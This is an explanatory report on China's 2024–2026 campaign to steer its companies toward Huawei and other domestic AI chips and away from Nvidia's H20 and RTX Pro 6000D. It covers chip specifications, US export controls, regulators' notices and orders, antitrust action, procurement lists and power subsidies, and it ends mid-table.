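# China's pressure on its companies to buy Huawei and other domestic AI chips instead of Nvidia's

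## The chips, the US export rules and China's first guidance in 2024

Since 2024, Chinese authorities have pressed the country's technology companies to buy AI chips from Huawei and other domestic makers instead of from Nvidia, the American market leader. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The pressure began as quiet advice to large buyers. In the summer of 2025 it escalated to notices, security questioning and reported stop orders, and Beijing also attached conditions to state money for data centers. In 2026 Beijing nevertheless let in some of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are more powerful than the chips in dispute the year before. Officials published little of this, so most of what outsiders know comes from news reports based on unnamed sources.

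The US government decided which Nvidia chips could enter China, and the Chinese government tried to influence how many of those chips its companies ordered. The companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, even in weakened form, in large part because of how the hardware works.

### What an AI chip does

A language model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, chips run large amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights a little each time. Running the finished model, called inference, has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

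In training and prefill, the chip fetches a weight from memory and applies it to many tokens together, so computing speed matters most. Engineers measure it in teraflops (TFLOPS), or trillions of arithmetic operations per second. In decode, the chip must fetch the weights again for every new token and does very little arithmetic with each, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the computing cores, limits its speed. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), engineers at Huawei and its Chinese software partner SiliconFlow, draw the same distinction in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. Huawei has since split its product line this way. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech for the company, Xu (2025) announced one version of Huawei's next chip with cheaper, slower memory for prefill and another with fast memory for decode and training.

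The software limits how much of this capacity a buyer can use. Developers write models in general frameworks such as PyTorch, and another layer of software translates their programs into instructions for the chip. That layer is CUDA for Nvidia chips and CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) for Huawei's Ascend line. Zuo and colleagues describe CANN as similar to CUDA, with a driver, a runtime that manages memory and execution, and libraries of ready-made routines. If a routine a model needs is missing or slow, someone has to write a better one before the chip can approach its specified speed. Companies also have to port any code they wrote directly for CUDA.

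Accounts differ on how hard it is to switch to Huawei's chips. Zuo and colleagues call porting "almost friction-free", but Huawei sells the chips and so has an interest in that claim. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* from 2025, Chinese companies still preferred Nvidia hardware and complained that Huawei's software was immature.

### Three chips compared

Three chips recur in the dispute. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with reduced computing power to comply with US export rules. Nvidia also made the RTX Pro 6000D only for China. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) describes it as a workstation chip that buyers can repurpose for AI. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which joins two processor dies in one package.

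The H20 figures below come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, and the 910C figures come from Tom's Hardware. Huawei's own figures for the 910C are close to these. Xu gave up to 300,000 TFLOPS for a machine with 384 of the chips, or about 780 each. The RTX Pro 6000D's bandwidth comes from a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms*, and its memory size from a disassembled card in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new RTX 6000D appears in teardown*. Its computing speed is blank because Nvidia had published no formal specifications for the chip when Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* examined it.

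| | H20 | RTX Pro 6000D | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB | 84 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 1.398 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s |
| Computing speed (16-bit) | 148 TFLOPS | no official figure | up to 800 TFLOPS |

By computing speed, the 910C beats the H20 more than five times over. A worked example shows why that lead can count for little in decode. Take a model with 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, it fills 140 GB, more than any of the three chips can hold. Operators can compress the weights to one byte each, which brings the total down to 70 GB, and the model then fits on a single chip of any of the three types. To produce one token for one user, the chip must read all 70 GB once. Dividing by the bandwidth gives the shortest possible time per token:

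- H20: 70 GB ÷ 4,000 GB/s = 17.5 milliseconds, or about 57 tokens a second
- Ascend 910C: 70 GB ÷ 3,200 GB/s = 21.9 milliseconds, or about 46 tokens a second
- RTX Pro 6000D: 70 GB ÷ 1,398 GB/s = 50 milliseconds, or about 20 tokens a second

The arithmetic adds almost no time. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a token requires about 140 billion operations. At the 16-bit speeds in the table, these take the H20 0.95 milliseconds and the 910C 0.18. Huawei's chip therefore saves less than a millisecond on arithmetic, but it spends over four milliseconds longer than the H20 waiting for data from memory. The 910C's extra computing speed would matter far more in training.

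A commercial service, however, processes requests from many users in a batch. The chip reads the model's weights once for the whole batch, but the amount of arithmetic grows with each request. On the figures above, the 910C becomes faster than the H20 once a batch passes about 23 requests, or about 46 if the H20 uses its faster 8-bit arithmetic. Long conversations favor the H20, because the chip must also read each user's stored context from memory, and users cannot share that context. The H20's hardware advantage is therefore modest and depends on the workload.

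Large models also need several chips working together. DeepSeek-R1, a widely used Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up the memory of at least seven H20s, six 910Cs or eight RTX Pro 6000Ds. The RTX Pro 6000D lacks NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, and probably relies on an ordinary PCIe connection instead. Tom's Hardware puts that connection at around 64 GB/s, against about 900 GB/s for the latest NVLink.

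Published tests support parts of this. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025), a paper on serving large models, reports experiments on a cluster that mixed two kinds of Nvidia chip, the H20 and the L40S. It finds the H20 better suited to serving language models because of its memory capacity, bandwidth and faster communication. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on a machine built from Huawei's dual-die Ascend chips and measured 1,943 tokens a second per chip in decode, compared with the 1,850 DeepSeek had reported on its Nvidia H800s and 2,172 in a published test on the H100. Ascend hardware can evidently serve a large model well, but this was Huawei's own test, it used 160 tightly linked chips for decode alone, and the engineers had tuned the software to the machine. A company whose programs already ran on CUDA could use H20s without that work.

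The successor to Huawei's 910C, the Ascend 950, had entered commercial use by September 2026, according to a reference page by Lockwood, and its decode version has the same 4 TB/s of bandwidth as the H20. In 2024, when the pressure began, the usual Huawei alternative was the older 910B.

### How US rules produced the H20

The H20 combines slow arithmetic with fast memory, an unusual pairing that results from what the US restricted. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department put Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips under export control. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, in which it cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 GB/s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). New rules in October 2023 covered those chips too, partly by taking into account a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, meaning performance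 relative to chip area. Nvidia then made the H20 by reducing the number of cores in the H100 design and keeping high-bandwidth memory.

That opening closed on April 9, 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export H20s to China (Kang, *US hits China with export restrictions on chips used for DeepSeek*, 2025). The government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*, 2025). The April restrictions also set a memory bandwidth threshold of 1.4 TB/s, which is why the RTX Pro 6000D has a bandwidth of 1.398 TB/s.

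The US government said in July 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H20 to China again. In August it approved the sales in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. By then Chinese officials were sending companies new notices against buying the chip.

### The Chinese agencies and window guidance

Several agencies in Beijing share responsibility. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) runs industrial policy for electronics and telecommunications, which includes promoting domestic chipmakers. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, influences large investment projects, including data centers. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data security and can challenge a product as a security risk.

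The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China's competition authority, gained leverage over Nvidia in 2020, when it attached conditions to the company's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service, one condition requires Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its graphics processors, which include its AI chips. In 2024, MIIT was steering some of the same customers away from those processors.

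It did so through window guidance, the usual name for unpublished instructions that Chinese officials give companies without a formal legal order. A company that ignores such guidance breaks no law, but it may still prefer to comply because it needs the same officials' goodwill for permits, projects and subsidies. Officials can tighten or drop an instruction without announcing the change, and outsiders have no text to check.

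### What officials asked for in 2024

Beijing had already helped Chinese chipmakers in other fields this way. Earlier in 2024 it told electric-vehicle makers to buy more from local chip suppliers, according to a Bloomberg report in Millennium Post, *China urges local cos to stay away from Nvidia's chips* (2024).

Qianer Liu's *Chinese Regulators Tell Local Tech Firms to Buy Fewer Nvidia Chips*, in The Information, was the first account to cover AI chips. Citing two people who worked with the companies, Liu reported that officials from government agencies had told technology firms to buy fewer foreign AI chips and more domestic ones. The firms included TikTok's owner ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

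In *China Urges Local Companies to Stay Away From Nvidia's AI Chips*, Li, Hawkins and Wu (2024) reported for Bloomberg at the end of September that several regulators, including MIIT, had issued window guidance in recent months to reduce the use of Nvidia products. The regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 in particular and directed them to Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips. One source said that a local trade group had passed on the same message. The fuller text in the Taipei Times (2024) gives two aims: to increase domestic chipmakers' market share and to better prepare companies for any further US restrictions. It does not list security risks as a reason. By August 2025, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), officials were also worried that Nvidia chips might allow location tracking or remote shutdown, which Nvidia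 denied.

Bloomberg's sources said the request was guidance, not a ban, and mentioned no quota, deadline or penalty. They said Beijing did not want to handicap its AI start-ups or worsen tensions with the United States. Officials also wanted Chinese companies to build the best AI systems they could, and would tolerate purchases of foreign chips where needed.

The basic story is fairly solid because the two reports come from separate newsrooms and agree on the direction of the pressure. The details are less certain because both reports rely on anonymous sources. MIIT, the Commerce Ministry and the CAC did not answer Bloomberg's requests for comment, and Nvidia declined to comment. Investors still took the news seriously. Nvidia's shares immediately fell 2.2%, and the following Monday shares in Cambricon and SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, rose by the daily limit of 20% (Meyer, 2024, *Nvidia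 shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar*).

One of Bloomberg's sources said some companies were disregarding the guidance and hurrying to buy H20s before a US ban they expected by the end of the year, while ordering some Huawei chips to please Beijing. The US restriction came in April 2025, a few months later than they had expected. Nvidia earned about $3.7 billion in China, including Hong Kong, in the quarter that ended in July 2024, over 30% more than a year before, but the guidance was only months old in September, so this figure is weak evidence of its effect. Companies that wanted Huawei's chips could not always get them. Meyer cites a Reuters report that ByteDance planned to train a model on the 910B but that Huawei was delivering the chips too slowly. ByteDance denied that it was working on a new model.

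## Notices, security questioning and stop orders against Nvidia

In the summer of 2025 Chinese officials went beyond quiet advice. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China publicly questioned Nvidia about the security of its H20 chip. Between July and October, according to news reports, officials also questioned Chinese buyers of the H20, told large companies to drop Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and began inspecting chip shipments at ports. The State Administration for Market Regulation also pursued an antitrust case against Nvidia that it had opened in December 2024.

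| Measure | Date | Agency | Demand | Legal basis | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summons over the H20 | July 31, 2025 | CAC | Nvidia must explain alleged security risks and submit documents | Three network and data security laws | Official statement |
| Notices on the H20 | Reported August 12, 2025 | CAC and other agencies | Companies should avoid the chip and explain purchases | No published order | Unnamed sources |
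| RTX Pro 6000D order | Mid-September 2025 | CAC | Companies must stop testing and cancel orders | No published order | Unnamed sources |
| Port inspections | Reported October 2025 | Customs, with the CAC | Chip shipments must pass strict checks | No published order | Unnamed sources |
| Antitrust case | December 2024 onward | SAMR | Nvidia must keep to the terms of a 2020 merger approval | Anti-Monopoly Law and the merger decision | Official statements |

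### The summons over the H20

About two weeks after Nvidia announced that it could sell the H20 in China again, the CAC summoned the company to ask about "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip. A summons (*yuetan*) is a regulator's formal demand that a company come in and explain itself, and a backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal access controls. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, confirms that the CAC asked for an explanation and supporting documents. *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translates the CAC's statement at greater length.

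The CAC said that serious security problems had recently come to light in Nvidia's chips. As evidence, it said that US lawmakers had called for tracking and location functions in advanced chips sold abroad, and that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had disclosed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as its legal basis. Geopolitechs points to one article in each (56, 44 and 64) that allows officials to call in a company when they find a significant risk. The company must then fix the problem or, under the personal information law, may have to commission an audit. These articles are about companies that run networks, process data or handle personal information. Nvidia's customers did those things with its chips, so the articles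 fit a chip supplier rather loosely. Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law does cover security defects in products, but a company that refuses to correct a defect, or whose defect causes harm, pays a fine of at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. Nvidia took in $4.6 billion from H20 sales to China in a single quarter of 2025, according to the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*.

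A summons is not itself a penalty. The greater risk to Nvidia was that the government might follow it with a cybersecurity review, a separate procedure that can bar a product from critical infrastructure. Thirteen ministries and agencies take part in the review system, including the NDRC and the Ministry of State Security. If they think a product may endanger national security, the review office asks the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission for permission to begin a review.

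The CAC opened a review of the American memory chip maker Micron on March 31, 2023, and announced on May 21 that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains. Geopolitechs reports that other Chinese companies also became wary of Micron, although the ruling did not bind them. In July 2025 officials had not mentioned a review of Nvidia, but a buyer who remembered Micron could still see the risk of spending heavily on H20s.

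### The evidence for a backdoor

Nvidia denied the allegation the same day, telling the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). The company later published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that also opposed any US requirement to build such controls. Nvidia argued that a secret control would give hackers a single point of attack, and cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found basic flaws. It distinguished a hardware kill switch from monitoring and diagnostic software that customers choose to run, so its denial does not rule out a customer installing software that reports on a chip.

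The CAC's argument from US legislation is weak. The bill, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in Congress in May 2025 and would require makers of high-end chips to add security mechanisms that detect smuggling. Lawmakers would have little reason to demand a function they knew the H20 already had. One sponsor, Bill Foster, a physicist by training, said the technical tools existed, but that doesn't show that Nvidia had built them into the H20.

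The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, offered stronger support for the CAC's case. In a passage Geopolitechs quotes, the plan recommends exploring "new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. The word "existing" suggests that some chips could already report on their location. However, the passage does not name the H20, and verifying a chip's location does not give the verifier the power to shut it down. A server can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message, having the chip sign its reply with a secret key, and timing the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply with a round-trip time of 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,000 kilometers of the server.

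The allegation is unproven on the evidence that the CAC put forward. The agency's statement gave no direct evidence of a backdoor, such as an undocumented command in the chip's firmware or unexplained traffic from a server that holds H20s, and it named no test or specific flaw. In its quarterly report of May 2026, Nvidia still described the matter as a question that China's government had raised in public, and promised to answer any follow-up questions.

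The Chinese case for caution is stronger if it concerns what the United States might do later. In *For Nvidia*, the analyst George Chen says people close to the CAC told him the regulator was worried that Washington could one day threaten China's security by disabling Nvidia chips remotely, and wanted to warn Nvidia and other American chip companies. Nvidia tells investors that the US government may require tracking and throttling mechanisms that could disable a chip used in an unauthorized place, and that such requirements could introduce vulnerabilities. A Chinese company that installs thousands of H20s will also depend on Nvidia's software for years, and it cannot easily prove that a complex chip contains nothing hidden.

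The Ministry of State Security had made a similar argument on WeChat on July 21, ten days before the summons. It warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors and suggested using domestic chips and operating systems for key confidential positions. That precaution is reasonable for a defense ministry or a power grid, but it is a much weaker reason to keep the H20 out of a data center used for video recommendations.

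### The August notices to buyers

The notices that officials sent to Chinese companies roughly followed this division between sensitive and ordinary uses. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (August 12, 2025) cited people familiar with the matter who said the authorities had spent the previous few weeks discouraging a range of firms from using the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, whether done by state enterprises or private companies. The sources said the letters to companies were not an outright ban. The full text in Advisor Perspectives compares the approach with China's earlier limits on Tesla cars and Apple iPhones at certain institutions. One person with direct knowledge said officials had begun to discuss extending the stricter guidance to more uses.

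In some letters, officials asked companies why they were buying H20s instead of local chips, whether the purchases were necessary given the domestic options, and whether they had found any security problems in Nvidia's hardware. The last question suggests that officials were still looking for evidence two weeks after the summons, though they may also have meant it as a hint.

According to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*, the CAC and other agencies called in Tencent and ByteDance to explain their H20 purchases and met with Baidu and smaller companies. A longer version in the Turkish outlet Harici, *China warns tech giants like Tencent and ByteDance over Nvidia H20 chip*, adds that, according to one source, Chinese officials feared that the documents Nvidia required customers to submit for US government review could contain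 sensitive information. This concern is more plausible than the one about a backdoor, because the license procedure itself would give the documents to the US government.

The Financial Times likewise reported that companies had to justify ordering H20s instead of domestic chips, and that some planned smaller orders after the questioning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia responds to claim China is urging local companies to avoid Nvidia*. Firms could still buy the H20, but their managers knew that officials preferred domestic chips.

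*Beijing pressures firms over Nvidia’s H20 chip* (2025), a briefing from the policy research firm Trivium China, cites US media reports that the CAC had told more than a dozen technology companies at a meeting to halt H20 purchases. This seems to conflict with letters that only discouraged use, but both accounts could be accurate. Several agencies were involved, and officials may have told large buyers to pause purchases while answering questions and sent milder letters to everyone else. No news outlet published a letter, so outsiders cannot compare the wording.

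Bloomberg interviewed more than half a dozen people for its story, and neither MIIT nor the CAC answered its requests for comment. Nvidia has since told investors, in its May 2026 report, that the Chinese government had encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors and discouraged them from "purchasing, importing, or using" Nvidia's data center products, including those made specifically for China. This statement does not confirm the details of any notice, and Nvidia has an interest in explaining its lost sales. But a listed company can face legal consequences for misleading its investors, so the statement deserves more weight than an anonymous remark.

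In August 2025, Nvidia responded mainly to the strictest part of the guidance. The company told Tom's Hardware that the H20 was not a military product or meant for government infrastructure, and that China had never relied on American chips for government operations. If so, a rule covering only government work would have had little effect on Nvidia's sales. Far more of its business was at risk from the questioning of Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu.

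The questions also point to a motive beyond security, because officials wanted to know why companies were not buying Chinese chips. One of Bloomberg's sources said the push also covered AI chips from AMD, Nvidia's American competitor, although it was unclear whether any letter named AMD's MI308. The CAC had not accused AMD of anything in its July statement, but security might still explain AMD's inclusion, since a US tracking requirement could apply to its chips too. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, saw the push as industrial policy. He told Bloomberg that Beijing seemed to be using regulatory uncertainty to reserve enough of the market to absorb whatever Huawei could supply, while leaving companies free to meet the rest of their needs with H20s. His reading explains why officials did not impose a ban.

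### The order to drop the RTX Pro 6000D

In mid-September the CAC went further and told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's newer chip for China, and to cancel their orders, three people told the Financial Times. Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) summarizes that story. Several companies had indicated that they would order tens of thousands of the chips and had begun testing and verifying them with Nvidia's server suppliers. Later the same day, Bloomberg confirmed the instruction through its own sources, who asked for anonymity because the decision was not public.

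The order gave companies less choice than the August notices had. A company that received a notice could write back and justify its purchase, but this time the CAC told companies to end work they had already started. The amount of business Nvidia lost is less clear, because Reuters had reported weak demand for the RTX Pro 6000D among major firms, and companies that had indicated interest may not have placed paid orders.

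When asked about the news in London that day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he was disappointed but that China and the United States had "larger agendas to work out" (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*). He neither disputed the story nor confirmed any of its details.

Many readers first heard of the order as a general ban on Nvidia. The Financial Times initially wrote that the CAC had told companies to stop buying "all" of Nvidia's AI chips, then removed the word "all". Bloomberg corrected its summary of the report to match. By then other outlets had repeated the broader claim, including Engadget in *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips*. In October, the Financial Times again described a general ban, writing that regulators had told companies in September to end orders and testing for "all Nvidia products".

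A ban on every Nvidia AI chip would have turned the August guidance on the H20 into a prohibition and barred any later model in advance, whereas an order against one chip leaves Beijing free to decide case by case, as it did in 2026 when it let in some H200s. The broadest wording is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's report that, at the end of April 2026, it could still ship gaming and workstation chips to China if they fell outside US export controls.

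In the same report, Nvidia said it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data center computing market. The company blamed US export controls and said it could not make a competitive product that both governments would approve, so its statement does not prove a Chinese ban. The best-supported account of September 2025 is that the CAC told several large companies to drop the RTX Pro 6000D, while the government continued to discourage purchases of the H20.

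Regulators had reportedly concluded by then that domestic chips matched or exceeded the models Nvidia was allowed to sell in China, and that Chinese companies could do without those models. They had called in domestic chipmakers, including Huawei and Baidu, and asked them to report how their products compared with Nvidia's, according to a Financial Times account relayed by Engadget. The specifications make the claim of equal or better performance believable for the RTX Pro 6000D but less so for the H20, and they don't cover software or supply. The chipmakers also stood to gain from a favorable comparison.

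### Inspections at the ports

In October 2025, three people told the Financial Times that teams of customs officers had spent the past few weeks strictly checking semiconductor shipments at major ports. The inspections, which customs coordinated with the CAC, began as a way to make sure companies stopped ordering the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. Until then, officers had done little to stop chip imports as long as the importer paid the duty.

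The purpose of the checks seems to have widened quickly. One of the three people said that officers had begun checking all advanced semiconductor products, partly to catch smuggled high-end chips that the United States bans from export to China. The Financial Times had earlier found that traders smuggled and sold at least $1 billion worth of these chips in China in the three months from May 2025. Chinese officers were thus helping in practice to enforce an American rule that Beijing opposes. They also had their own reason to stop the smuggling, because a company that can buy smuggled Nvidia chips has less need for Huawei's.

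Two of the people said that some officers were also checking past import declarations for false statements about advanced chips. This may have worried companies more than the inspections did, because misdescribing a shipment to customs, unlike ignoring window guidance, may well be illegal. The Financial Times linked the campaign to an investigation of Tower Research, an American trading firm, over alleged smuggling of hardware that included advanced chips.

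Chinese customs did not respond to questions from Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment, according to The Standard's *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports FT reports*. All the details of the campaign therefore come from one newspaper's unnamed sources, and only one of those sources said the campaign had been extended to all advanced chips.

### The antitrust case

SAMR's case has the firmest legal footing of the measures against Nvidia, and it began before the others, which came in 2025. The regulator announced an investigation on December 9, 2024, over suspected violations of the Anti-Monopoly Law and of the terms on which it had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in 2020. Caixin's *Nvidia Asserts Commitment to Fair Competition Amid China Antitrust Probe* (2024) reports that Nvidia said the next day it was committed to fair competition, and adds that an amended version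 of the law exposes the company to significant penalties.

On September 15, 2025, two days before the news about the RTX Pro 6000D, SAMR announced its preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated both the law and the 2020 decision, and said it would investigate further, as Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025) reports.

Nvidia said in its filings that SAMR found the company had unfairly discriminated against customers in China by complying with US export controls. The controls required Nvidia to offer Chinese customers weaker chips than it sold elsewhere, while a condition of the merger required it to supply them on non-discriminatory terms.

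Nvidia cannot resolve this alone, because selling its best chips in China to satisfy SAMR would break US law. The finding also seems at odds with the other measures, since SAMR faulted Nvidia for giving Chinese customers inferior products in the same week that the CAC told some of those customers to cancel orders for one of them.

The timing suggests that Beijing also wanted leverage over Washington. SAMR made its announcement shortly before American and Chinese officials began a second day of trade talks in Madrid, according to Bloomberg's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025). Gordon notes that China has used antitrust investigations before to show displeasure with US trade policy. This does not prove that the legal claim is a pretext, since Nvidia accepted the condition and sold weaker chips, but the outcome may depend as much on negotiations between the two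 governments as on Nvidia's submissions to the regulator.

By early December 2026, more than fourteen months later, SAMR had still not announced a final finding, according to *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. SAMR could fine Nvidia or restrict its business in China, including its networking products. In April 2026 Nvidia became eligible to apply for release from the seven merger conditions, but they bind the company until SAMR formally lifts them. SAMR has kept two of the conditions confidential.

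On December 2, 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, said Nvidia's general counsel had disclosed a further commitment in a closed interview. To win approval for the merger, he said, Nvidia had agreed not to move certain critical technology to the United States. He did not identify the technology or say whether the commitment still applied. Nvidia declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether this was one of the two confidential conditions.

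## Procurement rules and subsidies for data centers

The notices on the H20 and the order against the RTX Pro 6000D covered chips that companies bought with their own money. Officials have also attached conditions to public money. A government that helps pay for a data center can require it to use domestic chips without having to argue that Nvidia's are a security risk. Officials already see the project's plans, and they can stop paying if the operator breaks the terms.

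A company that wants Nvidia chips can in principle refuse state funding, which is easier than refusing an instruction from its regulator. In practice, most data centers in China have received some state funding, according to Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025).

### The November 2025 guidance

Two sources told Reuters that the government had issued guidance requiring new data center projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. In the weeks before the story appeared on November 5, regulators had ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove all foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. For projects further along, regulators would decide case by case.

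The sources said the guidance covered Nvidia's H20 and its more powerful B200 and H200. The United States barred exports of the B200 and H200 to China at the time, but Chinese buyers could easily find them on the gray market. The guidance would therefore keep both legally sold and smuggled chips out of state-funded projects.

Reuters reviewed government tenders and found that AI data center projects in China had drawn more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. That total does not measure how much business Nvidia lost to the guidance, because it includes four years of funding, while the guidance applies to new projects. Reuters could not establish how many new projects the guidance covered. One source said that some projects had stopped before breaking ground, including a facility in a northwestern province that was to use Nvidia chips. A private technology company was developing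 it with some state funding.

The sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in certain provinces, and did not identify the agencies behind it. The CAC and the NDRC did not respond to Reuters' questions. When Reuters mentioned the guidance again in June 2026, it cited only its earlier report, so the evidence for this prominent rule remains limited.

Three imagined projects, each designed around H20s, show how the rule would work as Reuters described it.

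If a data center is 20% built and a city government has paid 2% of the cost, the company must cancel its H20 orders and remove any H20s already installed, because any state funding triggers the rule. Operators usually install chips late in construction, so the company would probably lose more from canceled orders than from removing hardware. It can still redesign the power supply and cooling for domestic chips. Reuters' sources did not say whether the company could return the 2% and keep its H20s.

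The second project is 70% built and has also taken state money. Regulators might let the company finish with H20s, make it use domestic chips for the remainder, or order it to replace everything. The sources gave no criteria, so the company cannot predict which. Replacement would cost more than in the first project, because the power and cooling systems are largely in place and the company may already have prepared its software for CUDA.

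The third project has no state money, so the rule does not cover it and the company may buy H20s, though officials may still ask it why. Private ownership alone would not exempt it, as the halted project in the northwest shows. It is unclear what counts as state funding. If officials include subsidized electricity, far fewer projects are free of state money than their owners might think.

### Quotas and procurement lists

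Shanghai had already set a less demanding target in guidelines that called for more than 50% of the computing and storage chips in the city's AI computing centers to be domestic by 2025. According to PC Gamer, an adviser in the data center industry told the South China Morning Post that this quota had since become mandatory nationwide. OODA Loop's *China mandates domestic firms source 50% of chips from Chinese producers* describes the requirement as applying to publicly owned data center companies. The Shanghai target is well documented, but the evidence for a national mandate comes from one unnamed adviser.

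The wording of Shanghai's quota does not specify how to count chips. A center with 1,000 Nvidia H20s would need more than 1,000 domestic chips to pass 50% by number. If officials counted computing speed instead, 186 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs would be enough, since each has up to 800 TFLOPS, compared with the H20's 148. Either way, the operator could keep its Nvidia chips, which the November guidance would not allow in a new state-funded project.

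In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that MIIT had put AI chips on a government procurement list for the first time, approving processors from Huawei and Cambricon, according to Agarwal's *China turns to domestic AI chips*. The list goes to ministries, state-owned companies and public institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers*. The list is part of Xinchuang, a long-running campaign to replace foreign technology in sensitive Chinese computer systems. The campaign had previously concentrated on replacing products such as Intel processors and Oracle databases.

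TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List* notes that MIIT added the chips before Washington approved H200 exports on December 8. The list was therefore not a response to the approval, but it gave public buyers a reason to ignore it.

Two state evaluation centers, one for information security and one for the protection of state secrets, released a second, public list on May 26, 2026. It gives the results of a "safety and reliability" assessment that covered AI chips for the first time, according to DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026). The nine chips that passed came from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads, as MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026) confirms from the official statement.

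The certificates last three years. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* describes the list of certified chips as a de facto catalog for government agencies and large state-owned companies. The list is the best-documented procurement measure because anyone can check which chips passed.

### Energy standards and electricity discounts

Officials first used energy efficiency as an argument against Nvidia. In March 2025 the Financial Times, citing official documents, reported that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) was advising companies to use chips that met new efficiency requirements when they built or expanded data centers. Nvidia's H20 did not meet them, according to *Nvidia China sales threatened by new environmental rules* (2025), a summary by Investing.com. The rules would have kept Chinese companies from buying the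 H20 "if strictly enforced", according to Harici's *Beijing's energy rules threaten Nvidia H20 chip sales in China*. Quartz adds that Nvidia's executives sought a meeting with the NDRC's chair, Zheng Shanjie, and that the company reportedly adjusted the chip to comply.

By November 2025, local governments were subsidizing electricity to offset the poor efficiency of Chinese chips. Several technology groups had complained to regulators that domestic chips raised their costs, according to Financial Times passages quoted in Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025). Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia responded with subsidies that cut large data centers' electricity bills by up to half. Only data centers that used domestic chips qualified, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*. These provinces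 were already offering energy subsidies and cash to compete for large projects, according to Harici.

Wccftech, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese chips are 30% to 50% less power-efficient than the H20. This could mean they need 30% to 50% more electricity for the same work, or that they do 30% to 50% less work with the same electricity, which is a larger gap. The table shows both cases for a job that takes 1 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) on H20s. It uses a price of 0.35 yuan (about $0.05) per kWh, which China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) gives for green power in Inner Mongolia.

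| Chips used | Electricity (million kWh) | Bill at full price (yuan) | Bill at half price (yuan) | Discount needed to match the H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
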